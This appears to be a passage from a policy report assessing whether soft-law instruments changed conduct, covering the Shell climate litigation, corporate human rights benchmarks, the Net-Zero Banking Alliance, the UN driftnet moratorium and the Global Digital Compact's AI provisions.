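The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024. It accepted that Shell has a duty to help limit dangerous climate change, and according to Milieudefensie's summary of the ruling, soft law still plays a role in interpreting that duty. But the court found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which one company must reduce its customers' emissions. It also doubted that an order would help the climate, since other companies could take over sales that Shell gave up. It judged Shell's existing plans for its own emissions sufficient.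 Nollkaemper, in *Lessons of a Landmark Lost*, warns against reading the judgment as a finding that companies have no duty to cut emissions.

The Dutch Supreme Court heard Milieudefensie's appeal on 22 May 2026. Shell's lawyer argued that governments, not courts, should regulate emissions (AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court*, 2026). The parties filed their last documents in July. The court's independent adviser was due to give an opinion around the end of 2026, and the judges are likely to rule in 2027. Milieudefensie began a second case in April 2026 to stop Shell from drilling new oil and gas fields (Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal*, 2026).

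Other courts have since reached different conclusions. Germany's highest civil court declined in May 2026 to impose climate duties on BMW and Mercedes-Benz (Chambers, 2026, *Climate Change Regulation 2026*). On 25 June a Paris court ruled that the oil company TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas (Sarliève, 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). The French judges could apply a statute, while Dutch judges had to derive the duty from an unwritten standard and then quantify it. Milieudefensie lost on appeal over the number.

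### How companies behave

The best-known measure of company conduct under the principles is the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, which has scored large companies in high-risk industries since 2017. Its publisher, the non-profit World Benchmarking Alliance, scores each company mainly on evidence the company has made public.

The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* (2020) covered 230 companies and found progress compared with earlier years, but the 30 car makers, new to the benchmark, averaged 12 percent, the lowest score for any industry up to then. In 2022, fewer than 5 percent of 129 food, electronics and car companies involved affected people when they dealt with human rights risks (World Benchmarking Alliance's *2022 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark shows some progress*, 2022). The 2023 round, on mining, oil and clothing companies, found transformative change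 at a few companies and slow improvement on average.

These scores are not strictly comparable from round to round. The rounds cover different industries, the 2020 round used only part of the method for most industries because of the pandemic, and the method changed in 2022 to give more weight to performance. The Alliance calls its results a proxy for good management and "not an absolute measure of performance" (quoted in Backer 2020).

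In the latest round, companies from Britain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Germany and France averaged 51.8 out of 100 for due diligence, while US companies averaged 34.1. *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us* (Cole, 2026) quotes the Alliance's human rights expert, who thinks stricter regulation may explain the gap. It cannot explain all of it, because Britain has no due diligence law like the French one. In the Alliance's broader ranking of 2,000 companies, most still fall far short of the 2011 Guiding Principles. Only 10 percent assess human rights risks in their supply chains, and fewer than 7 percent also act on what they find.

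### Practice or paperwork in France

The French law applies only to companies in one country above a size threshold, so researchers can compare them with companies it does not cover. In *Towards Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence*, Lafarre and Rombouts (2022) matched each of 64 listed French companies under the law with a similar company elsewhere. They compared the companies' human rights scores from the data firm Refinitiv, which run from 0 to 100. By 2018, the 24 French companies that had scored below the group's average before the law had gained over 12 points more than their matches. Companies with high scores changed little.

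The score depends heavily on what companies publish, and the law required them to publish a plan, so a company could have gained points without changing anything in its factories. Lafarre and Rombouts later repeated the work with revised data and again found gains, but they concluded in *Civil liability for lead firms in GVCs* (2026) that the gains more likely reflect better procedures and disclosure than less harm.

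Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues got the opposite result. They compared covered French companies with French companies too small for the law, 141 in all, from 2010 to 2023. After the law, the overall environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores of covered companies were 12 to 16 percent lower than the comparison predicted. The drop was concentrated in social and human rights scores, where the law increases the risk of lawsuits, and did not appear in governance or carbon emissions scores. They suggest that covered companies stopped tailoring their policies to please rating firms and focused on avoiding liability. They also suggest that honest risk maps may have exposed problems that earlier reports had hidden.

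Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison is weak. The two groups' scores were already following different trends before the law, and the statistical method has to correct for this. Companies also tend to score low when first rated and then improve, so the smaller companies may have been catching up. Both research teams used scores from the same supplier, so the choice of comparison group probably explains much of their disagreement.

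Spillover is a further problem for both studies. SKEMA Publika's *The 2017 French Duty of Vigilance Law* reports how managers at 20 companies said they had responded to the law. Managers at companies outside its scope said that clients covered by the law now demanded more reporting and traceability. If the law also changed the comparison companies, both studies misjudge its effect.

Court records show that Yves Rocher, which said it had published its vigilance plans for 2017 and 2018, filed them with the commercial court only in June 2020, after campaigners had sent a formal notice. In 2024 it sold the Turkish subsidiaries, so an order to improve its plan would have done little for the people working there, and the case continued mainly over compensation. In La Poste's case, the court dealt more directly with company practice, ordering La Poste to improve how it assesses subcontractors and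 to work with unions on a system for reporting concerns.

The law does not seem to have hurt companies financially. ESCP Business School reports that a comparison of 73 French companies with matched European ones found no long-term harm and some gains in efficiency. Supporters of the EU directive use such findings against the claim that due diligence is ruinous. Downs and colleagues would say the findings may instead reflect that the law has not yet required companies to do much that costs money.

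### Did the principles delay a treaty?

Human Rights Watch and other campaign groups wanted binding rules in 2011 and complained that the Council had endorsed the status quo. Critics feared that governments opposed to a treaty could now point to a respectable alternative. Something like this happened in June 2014. Ecuador and South Africa asked the Council to set up a group to draft a treaty on business and human rights, and the Council agreed by 20 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. The United States and the EU members on the Council voted against. A day later the Council adopted by consensus a Norwegian resolution supporting the Guiding Principles. By the end of 2025 the drafting group had held eleven yearly sessions without agreeing on a text.

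Ruggie replied that a single treaty covering all human rights and all companies would take many years and end up too general to be useful, and that the home countries of most multinationals would not join it. He was open to a narrower treaty on the gravest abuses. His defenders add that the principles never recommended relying on voluntary action. The official commentary recommends that states consider a "smart mix" of measures, including mandatory ones. France passed its law within six years of the principles' adoption.

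The defenders are probably right that the principles did not prevent a binding treaty. Governments had rejected the 2003 norms before Ruggie's mandate began, and those that voted against a treaty in 2014 would probably have done so without the principles. But the critics have the better argument that the principles have achieved too little. In 2021 the UN working group on the principles wrote that "voluntary approaches alone are not enough", and the statutes that followed cover only large companies in a few countries.

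The EU's retreat also supports the critics, because the amended directive took effect only 13 months after the Commission proposed the changes. A treaty would have been harder to weaken, but only for the states that ratified it, and Western governments have not joined the UN's 1990 treaty on migrant workers.

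## The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks cause few emissions in their own offices, but their loans pay for oil fields, power stations and steelworks. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which 43 banks formed under UN auspices on 21 April 2021, asked its members to bring that lending into line with net-zero emissions by 2050. Net zero is the point at which people remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they add. The alliance grew to nearly 150 banks. Its largest American members began to leave a month after the US election of November 2024, and on 3 October 2025 the alliance announced that its members had voted to close it. Unlike the UN Guiding Principles, the alliance had a list of signatories, so researchers could compare them with other banks. The researchers found that membership had no measurable effect on lending in the years before the big banks left.

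### What members promised

UNEP FI, the finance arm of the UN Environment Programme, hosted the alliance, but the banks led it. UNEP FI's launch announcement, *43 banks launch Net Zero Banking Alliance*, sets out the terms. Within 18 months of joining, a bank had to set targets for 2030 and 2050, starting with the most polluting sectors in its portfolio. Within 36 months, its targets had to cover all or most of a list of carbon-intensive sectors, such as coal, steel, cement, transport and farming. It had to publish its emissions every year and, within a year of setting targets, report progress against a board-reviewed strategy.

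These terms were much more precise than the principles of the UN Global Compact for business, but large banks still joined quickly. By July 2021 the alliance had 53 members with $37 trillion in assets, almost a quarter of the world's banking assets (UNEP FI, 2021).

The alliance's enforcement was weak. In *Business as Usual*, Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) call it one of the strictest climate initiatives for banks, but they could not tell whether a bank that missed its targets would face any penalty. The secretariat could remove a bank that failed to self-report. Members had four years to have a third party check their targets, and by the time of the study, the main body that validates such targets had approved those of only three of the 34 euro-area members.

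The alliance was accredited by Race to Zero, a UN climate campaign. In 2022 some American banks threatened to leave the alliance because the campaign's criteria for phasing out coal, oil and gas might expose them to lawsuits. The alliance later dropped the campaign's requirements. Triodos, a Dutch bank that favours divesting from polluters, called this "disappointing and discouraging". The Japan Times (2024) reported that GLS, a German bank, left because it found the rules too weak.

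### Did members lend differently?

The European Central Bank keeps a registry of almost every loan from euro-area banks to euro-area companies that owe a bank at least €25,000. Sastry and colleagues matched it with the alliance's membership list. Of 331 banking groups, 34 had joined, and most of these were very large. Members' assets averaged €446 billion in 2018, compared with about €30 billion for the other banks. Members also lent proportionally more to polluters, so they had more to change. Mining, which includes oil, gas and coal in these data, made up 1.39 percent of their worldwide lending, compared with 0.47 percent for other banks.

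In an earlier version of the paper, Sastry and colleagues found that members had cut lending to the sectors they targeted by about 20 percent, but banks outside the alliance had made the same cut. A before-and-after comparison of members alone therefore makes the pledge look effective, and a bank could truthfully have put the 20 percent figure in its progress report.

The main analysis takes the change in a member's lending to the sectors it has targeted, subtracts the change in its lending to other sectors, and then subtracts the same difference at banks that never joined. If a member with a power-sector target cuts its loans to power companies by 20 percent and its other loans by 5 percent, and outside banks do the same, the difference is 15 points in both groups and the estimated effect of joining is zero. The estimate could still reflect lower demand for loans among members' clients,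 so in their strictest version Sastry and colleagues used only companies that borrow from at least two banks, and compared how a member and a non-member treated the same company in the same year.

In that version, members' lending to targeted sectors rose by about 1 percent relative to other banks'. The 95 percent confidence interval, from a 2.7 percent fall to a 5.1 percent rise, rules out all but a very small withdrawal of credit. Members did not charge polluting sectors noticeably higher interest, and they were 3 percentage points more likely than other banks to take on new clients in the sectors they had targeted.

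The result for mining is less precise. Among companies with several lenders, the interval runs from a 13 percent fall to a 12 percent rise, which is wide enough to include a real effect. But most of these banks' mining loans go to companies outside the euro area, and a second set of supervisory data covers lending worldwide. Using that second set, Sastry and colleagues could rule out a relative fall of more than 4 percent.

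The alliance's launch terms stressed working with clients on their own transition, so continued lending to polluters might be consistent with membership. A steelmaker, for example, needs loans to build a cleaner furnace. Sastry and colleagues therefore also looked at the borrowers. Companies whose main bank joined the alliance were no more likely afterwards to adopt a validated climate target. Members did not speed up their funding of renewable power projects after joining. Among 844 companies in the EU's carbon market, which measures actual emissions, those whose main lender was a member cut emissions by about 1 percent more than others, a difference that chance could easily produce. The abstract says that the estimates exclude "even moderate-sized effects". That is true of the lending estimates, but the emissions estimates are compatible with a cut of 7 percent or more, which is large enough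 to matter.

Members did gain in reputation. After the alliance began, their overall ESG rating from the ratings firm MSCI rose by more than half a notch (AA to AAA is one notch), and their environmental score rose by 0.77 on a ten-point scale. Sastry and colleagues measured this among members only, so the gains would include any general rise in MSCI's ratings of banks.

The study has other limits. It ends in 2023, when only 24 of the 34 members had set sector targets. Those targets were for 2030, so some banks may have planned to act later. The euro area also has strict climate rules of its own, which may have pushed every bank in the same direction and left the alliance little to add. However, research on other loans found a similar result. *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks’ Climate Commitments* (Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2024) examined syndicated loans, which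 several banks make together to a large borrower. It found that banks had shifted away from high-emission sectors on average, but with no lasting difference between banks that had climate commitments and those that did not.

*Cross-border Green Lending* (Capera Romero and Artiga Gonzalez, 2025) provides the best contrary evidence. It found that banks increased their cross-border green loans after joining the alliance, mainly in rich countries. However, the same banks' conventional loans to green sectors often dropped substantially, so some of the growth may have come from labeling loans as green that would previously have been conventional.

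### The exits

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Goldman Sachs leaves on the 6th, Wells Fargo two weeks later, Citigroup and Bank of America on the 31st |
| January 2025 | Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase leave in the first days of the month, and Canada's six largest banks follow |
| April 2025 | Members vote to loosen the rules, and Triodos leaves |
| July and August 2025 | HSBC leaves, then Barclays and UBS |
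| 27 August 2025 | The steering group opens a vote on ending membership and pauses the alliance's work |
| 3 October 2025 | The alliance announces the result and closes |

The American and Canadian departures alone removed 22 percent of members' assets, according to ABN AMRO's *What does the NZBA exodus tell us about banks’ climate ambitions?*. They also came very close together. The six big American banks had been members for years, but after Goldman Sachs left, the other five followed in about a month. The fifth bank to leave attracts much less attention from the press and campaigners than a bank that leaves alone. Staying also becomes riskier as others leave, because politicians who object to the group have fewer large targets left in it.

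The alliance tried to keep its remaining members by loosening its requirements. The UNEP FI's *Guidelines for Climate Target Setting for Banks Version 2* (2024) required members to base their targets on limiting warming to 1.5°C. The April 2025 version referred instead to "well below" 2°C while striving for 1.5°C. According to BankTrack, a campaign group that monitors banks, members had previously been required to follow the guidelines or explain why they had not, but the new version only made recommendations. The alliance also dropped a rule that would have included bond and share issues in the targets from November 2025. Members approved the changes "overwhelmingly", Argus Media reported, and more than 120 banks still belonged to the alliance.

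Triodos left because it thought the new rules undermined the 1.5°C goal, and three of Europe's biggest banks left within four months despite the concession. HSBC's departure was the most telling because Noel Quinn, its chief executive in 2021, had chaired the bankers' task force that helped launch the alliance, and had said at the launch that he wanted to set the standard for the industry.

### Why they left

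Few of the banks explained why they left, so outsiders have had to infer the causes, and they usually point to American politics. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Republican politicians argued that banks were colluding against oil and coal companies by jointly promising to reduce fossil fuel lending. House Republicans published a report on "decarbonization collusion" in June 2024, and in January 2025 the Texas attorney general threatened banks over their climate commitments, according to Trellis' *With the NZBA in limbo, banks risk zombie net zero targets*. ESG Dive reports that some banks escaped state investigations after they had left the alliance and retreated from other climate policies.

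The euro-area evidence suggests that the charge of collusion was mostly wrong, since members were not withholding credit from polluters any more than their competitors were. But an investigation is expensive even for a bank that wins. The alliance's lawyers had tried to reduce this risk with a disclaimer in UNEP FI's *Supporting Notes for the Guidelines for Climate Target Setting Version 2* (2024), which makes each member responsible for setting its own targets independently, in line with its own business goals, and states that the document is not binding. The disclaimer is sensible legal protection, but it removes much of the reason for a joint pledge. A bank that gives up a profitable client wants assurance that its rivals will turn the client away too, and an arrangement that provided it would look much more like the collusion that the politicians alleged.

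The second explanation is lost business. An essay reposted by Changemakr Asia argues that European banks that sharply cut fossil fuel lending lost business to other banks and private lenders, and that loans to oil and gas companies reached a three-year high of $869 billion in 2024. This is a good reason not to keep the pledge, and the same difficulty affects the pause pledges that AI companies have withdrawn. It is a weaker reason for leaving the alliance, because membership had not, on average, made banks cut lending more than non-members did. Banks may have been anticipating the rule on bond and share issues, which would probably have been costly for Wall Street firms because they earn a great deal from such issues.

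Meanwhile, the benefits of staying had shrunk. Any rise in ESG ratings came early, and there is little sign that investors punished banks for leaving. In *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, Yildirim and Vanwalleghem found that founding members' shares fell by 2 percent on average when they joined. They interpret this as investors taking the promise seriously and expecting it to cost money. Later signings and exits had no significant effect on share prices. Because the founders all joined on the same day, other news about banks could have contributed to the fall, but the lack of a later reaction is consistent with investors no longer believing the promise.

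These explanations work best together. Politics explains the timing, since all six big American banks left between Donald Trump's election and his inauguration. But banks had already threatened to leave in 2022, and members of the steering group told Responsible Investor that they began rethinking the 1.5°C rule before the political change. In his 2024 shareholder letter, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had also written that the bank would use the word "commitment" much more reservedly. Banks could have resisted the pressure if membership had been valuable to them, but they lost little by leaving. Groups of insurers and asset managers with similar goals also folded or suspended work under similar pressure.

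Trellis reported that all the banks that left the alliance, except Wells Fargo, seemed to be keeping net-zero pledges of their own. But *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025), from the TPI Centre, a research group at the London School of Economics, describes banks replacing words such as "commitment" and "target" with "ambition" and "aspiration". The centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026) found that 36 of the world's largest banks had, as a group, lowered their climate ambitions over three years.

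Target-setting peaked in 2022 and 2023, then fell sharply. Founding members had to set their first targets within 18 months of joining, by October 2022, so the alliance may well have caused banks to set targets even though it did not change their lending. The decline is harder to interpret because it began in 2024, before banks left the alliance, and banks that had already set their 2030 targets did not need to set them again.

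### What the guidance is for now

UNEP FI still publishes the alliance's guidance, although the alliance has ended. According to ESG Dive (2025), the fourth version, published in October 2025, refers to banks in general instead of members. It recommends that banks set and disclose targets "individually and independently", measure the emissions of their lending every year, use established climate scenarios and review their targets regularly. Banks do not have to report to anyone on whether they follow these recommendations.

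Bank staff can use the guidance as a manual. In 2026 UNEP FI added papers on setting targets for cement, aviation and shipping, mostly collections of what banks already do. The Shinhan financial group paid for the translation of UNEP FI's Korean edition, *은행을 위한 기후 목표 설정 가이던스* (2025), which opens by reminding banks to obey antitrust law. UNEP FI credits its materials with helping almost 150 banks set more than 500 sector targets. Most of those targets date from the years when the alliance had deadlines, and nobody has published a count of the banks that have used the guidance since the alliance closed.

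## The UN moratorium on driftnet fishing

The UN's moratorium on large driftnets rests on General Assembly resolutions, which are not binding. By the end of 1992, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had nevertheless withdrawn their driftnet fleets from the high seas. Governments that resisted the moratorium risked losing sales to the United States, whereas banks that left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance lost little. None of the other six UN instruments changed conduct as quickly or as completely, although American trade law may have contributed more to this change than the UN text did.

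### What the nets caught

A driftnet hangs in the water like a curtain, with floats along the top and weights along the bottom, and entangles fish as it drifts. *Economic Effects of the United Nations Moratorium on High Seas Driftnet Fishing* (Huppert and Mittleman, 1993) describes vessels that commonly set up to 40 kilometres of net at a time. High-seas driftnet fishing grew after coastal states claimed 200-mile zones in the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union cut back foreign salmon fishing in their zones, so many Japanese boats moved to the open North Pacific, where no coastal state had authority over fishing, to catch squid. South Korean and Taiwanese boats soon joined them.

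In 1990, American, Japanese and Canadian observers sailed on 74 Japanese squid vessels, covering about a tenth of that fishery. *International Regulation of Driftnet Fishing* (Jenkins, 1993) reports that, besides 7.9 million squid, these vessels' nets entangled 81,956 blue sharks, 30,464 seabirds, 9,747 salmon and related fish, and 1,758 dolphins. At the same rate, the whole fleet would have entangled about 300,000 seabirds and 17,500 dolphins that year.

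The chairman of the Japanese squid driftnet association said "emotional" American environmentalists had misrepresented how many animals the nets killed unintentionally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Fishing Industry to Halt Use of Drift Nets*. The count is fairly reliable, since 29 of the observers were Japanese. It was less clear whether the animal populations could withstand such losses, and much of the argument at the UN was about which side had to prove its case.

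### The two resolutions

In autumn 1989 the United States and Japan submitted rival drafts to a General Assembly committee. According to Miyaoka's *State-Society Relations Under Foreign Pressure* (2016), this was the first time they had done so in UN history. The United States and 17 other countries wanted a moratorium from mid-1992 unless governments agreed that they could prevent unacceptable harm. Japan wanted a moratorium only if scientific data confirmed the need for one.

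The United Nations General Assembly adopted a compromise, *United Nations Resolution 44/225 On Large-Scale Pelagic Driftnet Fishing* (1989), on 22 December 1989. It recommended a moratorium by 30 June 1992, except in any region where the parties concerned jointly agreed on effective conservation measures based on "statistically sound analysis". Driftnetting was to end a year earlier in the South Pacific and not expand elsewhere on the high seas. The resolution did not cover small-scale driftnetting in coastal waters.

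Because the analysis had to be joint, the fleets could go on fishing only if their critics agreed. All three fishing nations helped collect data, and Huppert and Mittleman found that officials from those nations expected to keep their fleets in return. But many opposing governments wanted proof that the nets did not harm the ocean ecosystem, which was extremely difficult to provide.

On 20 December 1991 the United Nations General Assembly (1991) adopted Resolution 46/215 without a vote. According to the preamble, governments had reviewed the data and "failed to conclude that this practice has no adverse impact". Lack of proof that driftnets were harmless therefore counted against the fleets. The Assembly called for a 50 percent cut in fishing effort by 30 June 1992 and a full moratorium by 31 December 1992. This deadline was six months later than the previous one, but the resolution removed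 the exception for well-managed regions.

Yeong Gong, who directed South Korea's fisheries research institute, complained that the countries behind the ban did not apply this standard to their own fisheries. He had a point, since few fishing methods could meet it. But under Japan's rule, driftnet fishing would have continued until someone proved that it harmed an ecosystem scientists poorly understood.

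### The fleets before and after

Huppert and Mittleman counted the vessels that held licences for squid driftnetting in the North Pacific or were active in it.

| Fleet | 1988 | 1991 | 1992 | After December 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 463 | 454 | 426 | Withdrawn |
| South Korea | 140 | 142 | 139, of which 34 changed to other uses during the year | Withdrawn |
| Taiwan | 179 | 110 | 64 | Withdrawn |
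| Total | 782 | 706 | 629 | |

Smaller fleets used larger-mesh nets to catch tuna and similar fish. Taiwan, for example, had 113 vessels in the Indian Ocean in 1991 and 31 in 1992.

The table doesn't show whether the fleets halved their effort by June 1992. The number of vessels fell by only 11 percent that year, but governments could also cut effort by shortening nets or closing areas, and nobody knows how many licensed boats fished. The withdrawal at the end of the year is better documented.

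Earlier trends would not have produced that withdrawal. Japan's squid fleet had been shrinking slowly from 534 vessels in 1981, partly because its Fisheries Agency preferred fewer and larger boats. But the number of large vessels rose from 163 to 262 between 1981 and 1990, so the fleet may have been catching more. South Korea's fleet grew from 14 vessels to 157 over roughly the same period. Governments also spent money to end the fishery. Taiwan, for example, bought 93 vessels to turn into artificial reefs.

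Some owners tried to continue driftnet fishing. In 1992 the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society, a militant campaign group, entered the docks at Kaohsiung in Taiwan and reported 40 new or refurbished driftnet boats and another 27 being refitted. Other owners registered their boats in poorer countries to avoid scrutiny by their own governments. In May 1993 the US Coast Guard sent home two Chinese vessels that it suspected of violating the moratorium. The UN General Assembly acknowledged "substantial progress" in 1994, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Large-Scale Pelagic Drift-Net Fishing and Its Impact on the Living Marine Resources*, but it was still reaffirming the moratorium four years later (United Nations General Assembly, 1998).

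Driftnets now seem to be rare in the North Pacific. The multinational patrol that began as Operation Driftnet looks for all kinds of illegal fishing today. In 2026 its officers on a Canadian ship carried out 30 inspections and found 52 potential violations, according to the trade magazine National Fisherman. The magazine describes violations such as shark finning and misreported catches, but none involving driftnets.

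### Europe's exception

The moratorium did much less in the Mediterranean, although the Assembly had explicitly included enclosed seas. Resolution 46/215 does not define how long a "large-scale" net is. The European Community set the limit at 2.5 kilometres, so its fishermen could keep using shorter nets. The EU banned driftnets of any length for tuna, swordfish and similar species only from 2002, and exempted the Baltic Sea until 2008.

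Italy had several hundred driftnet vessels, and many of them ignored the 2.5-kilometre limit on net length. In July 1993 Greenpeace released film of Italian boats killing whales with nets well over the limit. American campaigners had to sue their own government to make it act, and in 1996 the US Court of International Trade ordered the Commerce Secretary to list Italy as a driftnetting nation, the first step towards sanctions. The two governments negotiated an agreement instead, and the United States listed Italy again in 1999 without banning Italian fish. In 2009, almost 17 years after the UN's deadline, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Italy had failed to control its driftnet fishing properly.

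### How the fleets came to stop

The United States began threatening trade sanctions before the General Assembly took up driftnet fishing. Under a 1987 American law, countries whose driftnets took American marine life in the North Pacific had until 29 June 1989 to agree to monitoring. Otherwise, the government would "certify" them under the Pelly Amendment, which allows the president to ban imports of their fish. Japan signed six days before the deadline. South Korea and Taiwan signed late, and the United States certified both but imposed no sanctions. The agreements put observers and satellite transmitters on the boats, and this monitoring produced much of the evidence that critics later used at the UN.

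The US Senate passed a bill in August 1991 to ban marine products from nations that kept driftnetting in defiance of the 1989 resolution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Korea Pressed to Ban Drift Nets* (1991). Taiwan announced the same month that it would stop by the following July. Japan held out longer. On 11 October it circulated another draft resolution of its own, which a United Nations General Assembly committee report reproduces. Its cabinet gave in in late November, after what a Washington source called "intensive pressure" from the US secretaries of state and commerce. The director of Japan's driftnet association said the government had gone over to the other side. South Korea's embassy in Washington said its government had no immediate plans to follow, partly because its ageing boats were fit for nothing else except hauling garbage, but its fleet also stopped on time.

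President George H. W. Bush signed the best-known American law, the High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act, in November 1992, after governments had already promised to stop. It therefore cannot explain the promise, but it gave them a strong reason to keep it. If a nation continues large-scale driftnetting, the law denies its vessels port access and bans imports of its fish. If that fails, the president can extend the ban to other goods, such as the televisions and cars Jenkins mentions. These sanctions are still in the U.S. Code, and Congress has since applied similar measures to other kinds of illegal fishing. NOAA Fisheries' *NOAA Engagement With Nations and Entities Under the Moratorium Protection Act* counts 78 listings of nations and other entities since 2009.

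Violations were also easy to see, which helped. A boat with tens of kilometres of net is hard to hide from a patrol aircraft, and campaigners could count the boats in port. The ban was simpler to check than a quota, because an inspector only had to find one long net on the high seas and didn't need to know how much the boat had caught. Europe partly lost this advantage by allowing nets of up to 2.5 kilometres, which inspectors then had to measure. Outsiders have no comparable view of a bank's loans or an AI company's internal tests. There were also few governments to persuade, since three licensed nearly all of the North Pacific fleet.

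In the South Pacific, the pressure came mainly from island states that feared for their albacore tuna. Japan's fleet there had grown to 65 vessels in the 1988–89 season, from 20 or fewer in earlier years. In June 1989, Japan refused a request to reduce it. In November, governments in the region concluded the Wellington Convention, a binding treaty that bans nets longer than 2.5 kilometres in members' waters and requires members to close their ports to driftnet vessels. The treaty affected Japanese companies that wanted to fish for tuna in those waters by other methods.

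Japan announced in July 1990 that it would stop driftnet fishing in the South Pacific, a year before the UN's deadline. Miyaoka describes this as a desperate attempt to save the North Pacific fishery, where Japanese driftnets caught about 14 times as much by weight as in the south. The regional campaign succeeded without a threat to Japan's exports, but it required Japan to give up a much smaller catch.

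### The resolution or the American market

Jenkins believes that without pressure from opposing nations, driftnetting "would still be flourishing today". Tennyson, in *Japan and Taiwan to quit drift netting*, also credits years of lobbying and then-recent threats of sanctions. But Huppert and Mittleman call UN Resolution 46/215 the most critical influence on the fleets, and say that governments decided to phase out driftnets only after the General Assembly had adopted it. That can't be right for Taiwan or Japan, which had announced their decisions earlier.

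But the UN did shape those decisions. Taiwan adopted the deadline in the 1989 resolution, and Japan adopted the timetable in the American draft then before the Assembly, which called for half the cut by June 1992 and the rest by December. The 1989 resolution had also made a moratorium the default, so Japan needed other governments' agreement to avoid it.

The 1991 resolution also gave the United States political cover. It encourages governments to act "individually and collectively" against driftnetting, a passage Congress quoted in the 1992 law. In 1991 a panel under GATT, the world trade agreement, had ruled against an American embargo on Mexican tuna that was meant to protect dolphins. With the resolution, the United States could present a driftnet embargo as enforcement of a standard that the whole Assembly had accepted.

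Italy's record suggests that the sanctions mattered more than the resolution. The same resolution and American law applied to Italy, but the US government was reluctant to use the law against it, and Italian boats kept using illegal nets for years. The comparison with Japan is imperfect because Italy's boats were small and scattered and the EU allowed shorter nets. Still, Japan probably would not have closed its fishery in 1992 if it had risked only criticism at the UN.

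Dinah Shelton, whose favourable verdict on non-binding norms Chetail quotes, included the driftnet ban among the case studies in *Commitment and Compliance* (2000), which she edited. The ban shows that governments will comply with a non-binding text, but it is poor evidence that they will do so without enforcement. It better illustrates the decentralised penalties that Downs and colleagues describe.

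### Was it an easy case?

Japan's squid driftnet industry was small. Miyaoka reports that it supplied 1.6 percent of the value of the country's fish catch in 1990, and that its association represented 454 vessels and about 8,000 people. The industry estimated that a ban would cost fishermen and squid processors $770 million a year, but the catch was worth only about $300 million. A government can afford to compensate an industry of that size. The rest of the fishing industry also had little reason to fight for the squid driftnetters. Some feared that campaigners would attack trawl nets next, but Miyaoka says the fear never became serious, because other rich countries also trawled on the high seas.

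The objection is largely right. The ban required the fleets to give up everything, but it cost the three economies little, and the United States might have hesitated to threaten a trade war over a larger industry.

An industry's small size was not enough to end it, though. Whaling was a smaller business than driftnetting, but Japan continued it for decades despite foreign pressure. Japan accepted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1984, largely because of American economic threats. In 1987 it began killing about 300 minke whales a year in the Antarctic under the whaling convention's exemption for scientific research, and it sold the meat. Many Japanese politicians and officials were more attached to whaling than to driftnetting. The driftnet fleets also had no exemption to use, because the General Assembly had removed theirs in 1991.

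## The Global Digital Compact and the UN's AI bodies

The Global Digital Compact has no rule on AI as precise or as easy to check as the driftnet ban. In the compact, governments promised to create two new UN bodies and did so within two years. They also promised to encourage better conduct but did not agree on how to measure it.

The General Assembly adopted the compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a declaration on reforming international cooperation. Russia proposed a last-minute amendment against UN interference in states' domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it, and then adopted the package without a vote. Unlike the Global Compact for Migration, the Global Digital Compact does not state that it is non-binding. But Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and governments undertook to carry out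 the compact while "respecting national policies and priorities".

### What governments promised on AI

The last of the five objectives in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* concerns AI. The others cover internet access, the digital economy, online safety and data.

| Promise | Deadline in the text | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Set up an independent scientific panel on AI | None | 40 members at work; preliminary report out in July 2026 |
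| Start a global dialogue on AI governance | None | First session in July 2026; second due in May 2027 |
| Consider ways to finance AI capacity in developing countries | Proposals due by September 2025 | Proposals made; money still short |
| Help developing countries build AI capacity | None | UN AI Resource Hub opened in July 2026 |
| Promote transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI | None | No agreed measure |

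The compact covers only non-military uses of AI. It has no numerical target for AI, although it sets 2030 as the date for connecting to the internet the 2.6 billion people who were still offline.

### What the text asks of AI companies

The compact places almost no specific duties on companies that build frontier models. In its objective on AI, governments ask the private sector only to invest more in AI capacity, and ask standards organisations to write compatible standards.

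Most requests to companies come under the objective on online safety and human rights. Governments "call on" technology companies to apply the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, carry out human rights due diligence and be more open about how their systems work. In the only one of these requests that mentions AI models, they call on companies to "continue to develop solutions" to harms from AI-enabled content, such as hate speech, by building safeguards into model training, labelling content or adding watermarks. A company that already watermarks its images could meet this request without changing anything.

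In another, potentially more demanding request, governments call on companies to develop "industry accountability frameworks" with governments and others, including standards and "auditable public reports". Such reports would go further than anything members of the UN Global Compact for business have to file. But governments set no date, named no auditor and did not specify what the reports should cover.

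The Global Digital Compact does not mention frontier models, tests for severe risks or conditions under which a company should hold back a model. Sixteen AI companies had made promises about such tests and conditions at the Seoul summit four months earlier, so governments asked for less than some companies had already offered. Companies may endorse the compact, but it does not require those that do to report on their conduct.

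### The scientific panel

Governments needed another eleven months to agree on how the two bodies would work. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution's full text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), sets three-year terms for the panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Each year they must publish a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report, and they may add shorter thematic briefs. Their job is to synthesise existing research. The resolution does not ask them to test models and gives them no right to see a company's internal results.

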